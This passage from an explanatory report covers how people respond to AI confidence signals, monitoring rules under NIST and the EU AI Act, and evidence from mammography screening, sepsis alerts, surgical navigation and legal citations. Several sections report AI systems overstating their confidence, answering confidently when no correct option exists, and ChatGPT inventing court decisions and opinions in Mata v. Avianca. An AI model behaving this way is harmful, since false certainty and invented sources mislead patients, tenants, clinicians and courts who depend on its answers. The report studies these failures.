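The NIST report sets no requirements. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law and how it affects society at large. Falling accuracy belongs to the first category, for which workshop participants asked for performance baselines and thresholds that trigger a review. The report provides no drift test or recommended threshold, so a firm would still have to do its own calculations, like those for the monthly audit.

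Rao and colleagues also found that companies have weak incentives to monitor. Customers may not pay for monitoring, and publishing incidents can expose a company to legal claims. Some participants complained that firms don't know what to monitor or what to do when they find an anomaly. Hospitals and banks have additional rules.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a monitoring system that collects and reviews experience from the use of their products, to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the product's technical documentation. The Act's definition of this monitoring includes no sample size or alarm threshold.

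The EU amended these rules in 2026. The original Act required the European Commission to prescribe a template for the plan in binding legislation. The amended version calls for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. In a summary, the Council of the EU presents the removal of the prescribed plan as a way to give providers more flexibility.

The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products covered by certain EU product-safety laws. But the same amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the monitoring duty also starts on those later dates, the first providers will have three months between the deadline for the Commission's guidance and the day their duties begin.

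## Experiments with people who see an AI's confidence

Suppose the tenant's assistant tells her that "thirty days" has only a 55% chance of being right. She might phone the court, ignore the number or stop using the assistant. The warning prevents harm only if it leads her to do something better than rely on the answer. Psychologists study how people respond to such warnings by showing them an AI's answers with different signals of confidence.

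### What models know and what users think they know

Chatbots rarely display a confidence number, so users have to judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared such judgments with the models' own confidence, computed from token probabilities. The researchers recruited 301 people online, who each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

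Of the participants, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations, and the other 179 read versions that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE, people reading wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
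| AUROC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People who read the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' token probabilities were a much better indicator of whether an answer was right, but the explanations did not convey this information.

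Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted the long ones more than the short ones, and the short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Across all three models, the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. They also suggest that the explanations may sound so sure because raters in preference training tend to favour long, detailed answers, or because a model that has already committed to an answer may generate text that supports it.

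The results for matched wording come from a simulation. The researchers assigned the doubtful and confident openings regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. To decide what counted as a match, they used the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the ECE was 0.20, a little over half the improvement shown in the table.

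Better judgment of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise their accuracy, because they could know an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. But they were told to rely on the model's answer and their own knowledge, whereas the tenant can phone the court, so a hedge might help her more than it helped them.

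### When a less accurate AI gives better joint decisions

A doubtful answer is more useful to someone who can replace it with a better one. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how this depends on the AI's accuracy and discrimination. They had 110 people watch three-second animations of dots in four colours and name the most common colour. Each participant gave an answer and a confidence, saw the AI's, and could then revise both. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. The researchers assigned each person to one of five versions of the AI, each with a preset accuracy and AUROC. The last column below gives the result of their formula for each version.

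| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was 11 points less accurate than the one in the first row, yet the people it advised ended up 11 points more accurate. The formula explains why. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's own. If the person rejects a share *u* of the AI's right answers and a share *v* of its wrong ones, then

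$$\text{joint accuracy} = a(1-u) + h\,[\,au + (1-a)v\,]$$

The first term is the share of cases where the person accepts a right answer from the AI, and the second is the share where the person rejects the AI's answer and then answers correctly. With an AUROC of 0.99, the best cut-off rejects about 5% of the AI's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. For the less accurate AI this gives 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.57 × (0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.95), or 78%. With an AUROC of 0.5, a person does best by accepting every answer, which gives 66%.

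The reversal depends on an extremely good confidence signal. If the less accurate AI had an AUROC of 0.76, which is closer to what language models achieve, the formula would give 65%, slightly less than people would get by always following the more accurate AI. The formula also assumes that people are as accurate on the cases where the AI is wrong as on the rest. If they were right on only a third of the answers they replaced, the 78% would fall to about 67% and nearly all the advantage would disappear. Li and Steyvers note that someone who knows almost nothing should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters in that case.

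People and AI systems often struggle with the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment by Zhang and others in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because participants also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

### Misleading confidence and rejected advice

A misleading confidence label can cancel most of the benefit of an AI's advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people attempt 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering, people saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, moderate or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), misleading on seven and moderate on five. People's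 accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

Much of the lost benefit came from people rejecting correct advice that had a low-confidence label. For people who had started with a wrong answer, the researchers calculated an index that is 1 if they reject correct advice as often as they accept it, and higher if they reject it more often. The index was 0.54 with helpful labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. Misleading labels also made people more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and a similar index for this rose from 0.14 to 0.46.

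Even a perfectly calibrated system produces the misleading labels that Fregosi and colleagues call miscalibrated, since some of its low-confidence answers are right. The experiment is therefore more informative about discrimination than about a system whose confidence numbers are all ten points too high. The helpful and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the result.

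Rejecting a low-confidence answer can be a mistake even when the confidence label is accurate. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% of the puzzles right. Someone with that record should accept an answer that has a 40% chance of being right, but they can't tell from the words "slightly confident" that the AI is still more likely to be right than they are.

People also reject too much advice from systems with a good record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of the answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. Judging from the reported statistics, the study had only about 27 participants.

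Fregosi and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Vodrahalli and others (2022) that making an AI seem more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's decisions. Underuse of the AI's advice may explain this finding. Exaggerated confidence would help when people are rejecting good advice, but it would also make wrong answers more persuasive.

On a four-point usefulness scale, participants in the puzzle experiment gave high-confidence advice an average rating of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the confidence label was helpful (2.21) or misleading (2.09) made much less difference. A company that designs its assistant to maximise user ratings would therefore have a reason to remove expressions of doubt.

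### Numbers, hedges and highlighted passages

A number lets the tenant compare the assistant's chance of being right with her own, or apply a threshold. But people may disagree about what counts as a high number. Fregosi and colleagues chose verbal labels for this reason, noting that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. In the experiment by Zhang and others, people tended to trust predictions with confidence above 80% and doubt those below 60%.

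People understand verbal hedges. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in all three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that language models translate such phrases into probabilities much as people do on average. But a hedge helps only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, without making them more accurate.

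Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered "velocity". When prompted to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version ended with a different, wrong option. A safer design would add the hedge to the original answer and leave the explanation unchanged.

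Explaining why an AI is uncertain may not help much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people made decisions with AI advice that came with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. People were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (about 5.6). The type of explanation made no significant difference.

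Highlighting can show which part of an answer to check. The probes that Obeso and colleagues built could mark a doubtful deadline in a long reply, so the tenant would know to verify that rather than the filing fee. Most experiments with highlights instead mark the parts of an image or document that support a classifier's answer. According to Steyvers and colleagues, the evidence that such explanations improve decisions is mixed. Explanations that point to specific evidence in words look more promising. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that explanations citing evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

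### People and chatbots as judges of themselves

A person deciding whether to accept advice also needs to know how good her own answer is. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study by He and others of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. It also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally.

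*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and chatbots judge their own performance. In one experiment, 164 people tried to identify 20 quick sketches, as in Pictionary. They estimated their score before and after the main round, without learning which guesses were right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did the same task 30 times.

| Average number of sketches out of 20 | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
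|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People's estimates moved closer to their real scores after the task, while both chatbots' estimates moved further away. The average human estimate fell by only about a quarter of a sketch, but the typical error in a person's estimate shrank from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from doing the task, for example by noticing how easily an answer came to mind. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, that the chatbots in the wider study also tended, if anything, to become more overconfident after doing a task.

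Confidence in single answers can be useful even when the estimate of the total score is bad. The AUROC for individual sketches was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, although Gemini's figure rests on only about 28 right answers. On a harder task, predicting American football results, discrimination was poor for both people and models, with an AUROC of 0.52 for the 502 human participants, 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Google's Bard. The people were not overconfident on this task, as they expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%.

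These chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The results for people will probably hold for longer. Danny Oppenheimer told Bittel that people practise reading signs of doubt in others from birth, such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and that AI gives fewer of these signs.

### Learning to discount a system, and ignoring it

Users who know that an assistant is overconfident can adjust for it. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 participants saw an AI's answer and confidence in a dot-counting task and had to learn from experience to predict whether the AI was right. With one version of the AI, the best rule was to expect a right answer when its confidence was above 50%. With an overconfident version, adjusting meant raising the cut-off to 75%. Another version was right more often when its confidence was low than when it was high.

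Experience with an AI does affect how much people rely on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed influenced whether they accepted an AI's predictions more than its stated confidence did. The participants who judged dot colours for Li and Steyvers came close to the best possible use of the AI's confidence, but they saw the correct answer after every trial. A lawyer who checks hundreds of answers a year could learn in a similar way, but the tenant asks only one question and may not learn the right answer until the court rejects her appeal.

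People could learn to ignore frequent warnings, especially if most are false alarms, as with the monitor in the previous section whose alarms were right only 8% of the time. The dot and puzzle experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because the AI was wrong on at least a third of the cases, so doubt was often justified, and because sessions of 20 or 100 trials are much shorter than months of daily use.

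UC Irvine's *Beyond Accuracy*, a pair of talk abstracts, describes an experiment with a deliberately annoying AI assistant. People were not very good at judging when they should use it. An assistant that waits to be asked would therefore miss some cases where people need help, but people may turn off one that interrupts too often. The researchers propose modeling when people get annoyed, so that the assistant speaks only when the likely benefit is worth the risk of annoying them.

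### From online tasks to professional work

Short online tasks can show that confidence signals change what people do, and in which direction, but the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to professionals such as surgeons or lawyers. The participants had little to lose; Li and Steyvers, for example, paid theirs $6 for about half an hour. Professionals usually have more time for each decision and may be liable for the result.

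Expertise could make the same signal much more valuable. System B, the example from the first section, gave 1,000 answers, of which 700 were right. Suppose its 400 doubtful answers go to someone who gets a third of them right. The number of right answers then falls to about 673. If they go to a lawyer who gets 98% of them right, it rises to 932. She would reach that accuracy only if she checked the doubtful answers properly, and the experiments with lay people can't show whether she would.

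A few studies have involved medical work. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites Tschandl and others (2020), who found that AI assistance improved diagnostic accuracy more with confidence scores than without them. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others on how showing confidence affects how much clinicians trust and rely on a decision-support system.

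## Evidence from medicine and surgery

Breast screening is a much harder test of warning signals than puzzles given to online volunteers, because professional radiologists read the mammograms and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they miss. It has also produced the best evidence so far that an AI's score can show which cases need more human attention.

### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only a few women per thousand. MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, tested whether an AI score could pick out the women who need the second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report results for 105,915 women. Once the images were taken, a computer assigned each woman at random to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported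 reading, which worked as follows:

1. Transpara, a commercial system, gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its scale is meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. Examinations that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those that score 10 go to two.
3. At levels 8, 9 and 10, the system also marks suspicious areas. The radiologist reads the images without the marks, then switches them on.
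4. Roughly the top 1% of examinations carry an extra flag. The radiologist should recall these women for more tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. If the software fails to produce a score, the examination gets ordinary double reading.

The last two rows of the table come from the trial's final results, published a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

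| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading and almost no extra false alarms. Nearly all the reduction in reading came from using one reader instead of two for about 49,000 examinations.

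The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval was from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. AI-supported reading was no worse by that standard, but the trial doesn't show that using AI prevents interval cancers.

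The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. The next screening might have caught some of them at a larger size, while others might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer still raises sensitivity, which is the share of all known cancers that screening found. If screening with AI had found only 11 extra cancers, matching the fall in interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77% instead of 80.5%. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and AI did not increase detection of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

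The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing who gets a second reader. Radiologists also saw the scores and the marks. The researchers intended this because they expected a low score to discourage needless recalls and a high score to make radiologists look harder. Radiologists still often overruled the system, recalling only 38.9% of the women with the extra flag (about 255 of 655). Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls by more than a third.

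*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, also describes a safety check after 80,000 women had joined the trial. To pass, AI-supported reading had to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it detected 6.1. The limit was loose, because standard double reading detected 5.1 per 1,000 and AI-supported reading could have detected 40% fewer than that and still passed.

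### How a risk score differs from confidence

Most women with a score of 10 don't have cancer. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10. If that was also true in the full trial, about 300 of the 338 cancers were among the 3,800 women with that score, which is 8% of those women. The other 40 or so were among the 49,000 women with lower scores, fewer than 1 in 1,000.

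If the system always answers "no cancer", its confidence in that answer is 1 minus the risk of cancer. The answer would be right for about 92% of the women who score 10 and for more than 99.9% of the rest. In MASAI, the least certain "no cancer" answers therefore go to a second reader, as they would under a confidence threshold.

Risk and confidence come apart when the system can also answer "cancer". If *p* is the true probability of cancer, the confidence in the likelier answer is

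$$\text{confidence} = \max(p,\,1-p)$$

A system that sends only the riskiest cases to a person would choose different women from one that sends only the least certain cases. An examination with a 98% probability of cancer has very high risk and very high confidence, while one with a 50% probability has lower risk but the lowest possible confidence.

The levels are also ranks, not probabilities. A score of 5 is meant to indicate that an examination is more suspicious than about 40% of examinations, not that it has a 50% chance of showing cancer. The MASAI papers call the scale "calibrated" in the sense that each level should receive about a tenth of examinations. In the trial only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women than expected had two readers. A low score also isn't evidence that the system recognises the kind of image it has received, since an unfamiliar image could get a 2.

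### The safety net in PRAIM

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, used a system that abstains on uncertain cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose to use an AI-supported viewer made by Vara.

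The software scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). One model, tuned to miss few cancers, tags examinations as "normal". Another, tuned to raise few false alarms, is used for a "safety net". The thresholds were set using past German examinations so that about 60% would be tagged "normal" and 1.5% would qualify for the safety net. The remaining examinations get neither.

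Radiologists can see the "normal" tag before they open the images. The safety net stays silent until the radiologist has finished. If the radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious but its score is above the upper threshold, an alert appears, shows the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. This order prevents the alert from influencing the first judgment. In the AI group of 260,739 women, the numbers were:

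| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the 8% of alarms that were correct in the earlier example of a monitor for rare failures. Yet radiologists accepted nearly half the alerts. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations and 16 seconds on those tagged "normal". A wrong alert did relatively little harm, because the radiologist could reject it before anyone contacted the woman.

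Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them, since one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a group discussion. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were present in the cases where radiologists did not accept the alert, 1,156 in all, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

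The software can also make the opposite mistake and tag an examination as "normal" when cancer is present. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. The true number is probably higher, because the count excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. A reassuring tag could also make radiologists less careful.

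After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Some read the "normal" ones in the AI viewer and the rest in their old software. At first the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and using different viewers made group discussions awkward.

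The researchers learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the radiologists involved and whether the software had tagged the examination as normal. The adjustment made a big difference, because before it the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without (38.4). A test with a placebo in place of the AI found no sign of leftover bias, but its 95% interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%. The increase in detection is fairly believable because it agrees with the randomised trial, but the claim about recalls depends much more on the adjustment. Vara, which sells the system, employed some of the researchers.

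Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15% compared with the control group, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag would have been missed. The study did not test this arrangement on patients, and it would remove the only check on the tag.

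### Learning when to defer

The PRAIM thresholds are set to select a fixed share of cases, which doesn't guarantee that the AI is better than a radiologist on the cases it handles. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) proposed for a hypothetical medical setting, instead learns from past cases when to use the AI's opinion and when to defer to clinicians. Suppose that among past mammograms with scores below 0.1, the AI was wrong on 2 in 1,000 and clinicians on 4 in 1,000, while for scores between 0.3 and 0.6, the AI was wrong on 80 in 1,000 and clinicians on 30 in 1,000. CoDoC would then use the AI in the lower range and defer to clinicians in the upper one. The score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, as long as it separates the cases where the AI is more accurate from those where clinicians are.

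On past cases from a UK screening programme, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers. Past cases can't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the difficult mammograms. Also, if only the AI would have flagged a mammogram, the woman wasn't recalled for further tests at the time, so whether she had cancer may be unknown.

### Shifted scores in the NHS

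A threshold that worked on past cases can be wrong on the first day of use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. (The sensitivities are not comparable with MASAI's, which counted cancers over a shorter period and measured the whole reading procedure.)

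The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. This revealed a distribution shift that required them to recalibrate the thresholds. If the sites had used the old thresholds for real decisions, the scores and flags would have looked normal to radiologists.

A silent trial like this can detect some shifts before any diagnoses arrive. Suppose a hospital expects the system to flag 10% of mammograms, and it flags only 60 of the first 1,000. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Lowering the threshold solves the problem only if the new scores still rank the women correctly. Checking the ranking requires confirmed diagnoses, which accumulate slowly. At the detection rate in the past cases, about 7.5 per 1,000, a sample of 9,266 would contain only about 70 cancers.

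Software updates can also change the scores. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the AI models. The company monitored the predictions throughout, but hospitals that install such a product need to know that last year's accuracy figures may be for a different model.

### Sepsis alerts that missed most patients

The best-known failure of a deployed medical model involves sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, supplied a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when that risk is high. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* cites earlier research on admitted patients, in which the model's first version caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

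If 70 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would flag 23 of them, miss 47 and raise about 169 false alarms. Staff will notice the false alarms, but a missed patient looks the same on the screen as a patient who isn't at risk. A hospital can find the 47 missed patients only by comparing the alerts with later diagnoses. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

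A prediction model's test results at one hospital may not be valid for another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of the sepsis model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside evaluations. Some of that spread may come from how researchers count successes. Many give each patient the highest score from the whole stay. If doctors start treating a patient for sepsis on Tuesday and the model's score first passes the alert threshold on Thursday, this method can count the alert as a success even though it came too late to help. The model also uses medication data, so its score could rise because doctors have already started treatment.

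Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, whereas each health system trains the second on its own patients. In a study of 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems, the second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement over the worst results for the first. But the *Multicenter Prospective Validation* found that staff received a great many alerts, few of which were correct, and that performance varied considerably between institutions. It recommends local testing and ways to silence repeated alerts.

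A vendor's AUROC can be accurate but give little information about the alerts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined outside evaluations of another Epic model, which predicts when a patient's condition will worsen. Across 542,983 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. In one evaluation, a threshold of 41 caught 50% of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of alerts were right. Raising the threshold to 54 made 14% of alerts right but caught only 24% of those patients. Because the model missed at least half of the patients who deteriorated at both thresholds, the absence of an alert is not a reason to stop monitoring a patient.

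### Language models and medical questions

A mammography or sepsis model always answers the same question, but users can ask a chatbot anything, including questions it shouldn't answer. Liu and colleagues say a clinical system may need to answer "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, when important information about the patient is missing or when the question is outside its scope. It should then send the case to a clinician.

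MetaMedQA (Griot and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tests models' metacognition with multiple-choice medical questions. Some concern an organ that doesn't exist, so a model can't have learned the answer. Others lack a correct option or can't be answered as written. The models could choose "none of the above" or "I don't know", and they also rated their confidence. All twelve models had serious weaknesses and often gave confident answers when the correct option was missing.

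Questions that leave out the correct option are closer to medical practice than questions about an invented organ. A doctor may ask a chatbot to choose between three diagnoses when the patient has a fourth, and a model that always picks from the list will reinforce the doctor's mistake. But the test used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newer models in the satellite-image test described earlier usually abstained when the form offered that choice. An exam also can't show whether a model would ask for a missing blood test during a real consultation.

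### Confidence and self-correction in surgery

Navigation systems for sinus surgery show the position of an instrument on a scan of the patient's head. They align the scan with the patient, often by matching points on the face. A close match at those points doesn't guarantee accuracy deeper in the head. If the alignment is rotated by 1 degree around a point on the face, an instrument tip 100 millimetres away appears about 1.7 millimetres from its true position. A useful confidence estimate would therefore give the likely error at the tip, where the surgeon is working.

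Reuters reported in 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received many more reports of malfunctions and injuries involving the TruDi Navigation System, a product for sinus surgery, after its maker added AI. Some of the reports alleged that the system had shown instruments in the wrong place. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to the injuries.

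Such reports can't establish that the AI caused an injury, or even that the system malfunctioned. They also can't show whether surgery became more dangerous, because they don't include the number of operations. If reports rise from 10 in 1,000 operations to 50 in 10,000, the count is five times as high but the rate has halved. Publicity and lawsuits can lead people to report more events, while other events go unreported. To find out whether the AI caused an injury, investigators would need the recorded instrument positions, the software version and a comparison with similar operations done without the AI.

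Experimental robots can correct some of their own mistakes. Kim and colleagues described a robot, SRT-H, in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that carried out the part of a gallbladder removal that involves clipping and cutting the duct and artery. One model processes the camera images and generates instructions in words, including corrections when a movement goes wrong. A second model turns the instructions into movements. This is monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens' sense, and it lets the robot recover without engineers having to list every possible error in advance.

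The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human help. They had been removed from pigs, so there was no bleeding or breathing to handle. Eight successes are also too few to show that the procedure is safe, since a robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Correcting a poor grip is also different from recognising that no correction will work and that a surgeon is needed.

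### What the FDA proposes

In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed that the labelling of AI-enabled devices describe their performance and known limitations. It also encouraged manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release. A surgeon couldn't determine from an average accuracy figure on a label how far off the instrument display might be in a particular operation.

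Manufacturers have a legal duty to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. This reporting works better for visible accidents than for missed warnings. When a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who later dies, doctors may attribute the death to the disease and never suspect the software. To find such failures, a hospital has to check a sample of the patients who triggered no alert.

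## Evidence from legal and financial advice

Law has an unusually detailed record of AI mistakes because when a court catches a lawyer citing an invented case, the judge often describes the error in a public decision. A hospital, by contrast, has to search for the patients its software missed. Financial advice leaves a much less useful record than law does, because its results may take years to arrive and depend heavily on luck.

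### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, summarises the case. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

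*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of how models choose legal authorities, reports that the database listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Most of the people involved are not lawyers. In April 2026, when the total was 1,345, they included 803 people representing themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, since updated).

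Like the injury reports about the surgical navigation system, these counts don't give an error rate. With some exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It omits inventions that nobody noticed and doesn't record how many filings were written with AI. The count can therefore rise while the error rate falls, if people file more documents written with AI or courts catch more of the inventions.

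In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often eight models, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT, invented citations in the same 92 legal drafting tasks. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as invented if the case did not exist or its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The tasks resembled filings that had already got people into trouble, so the rate for other legal documents may differ.

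### Errors in a long document

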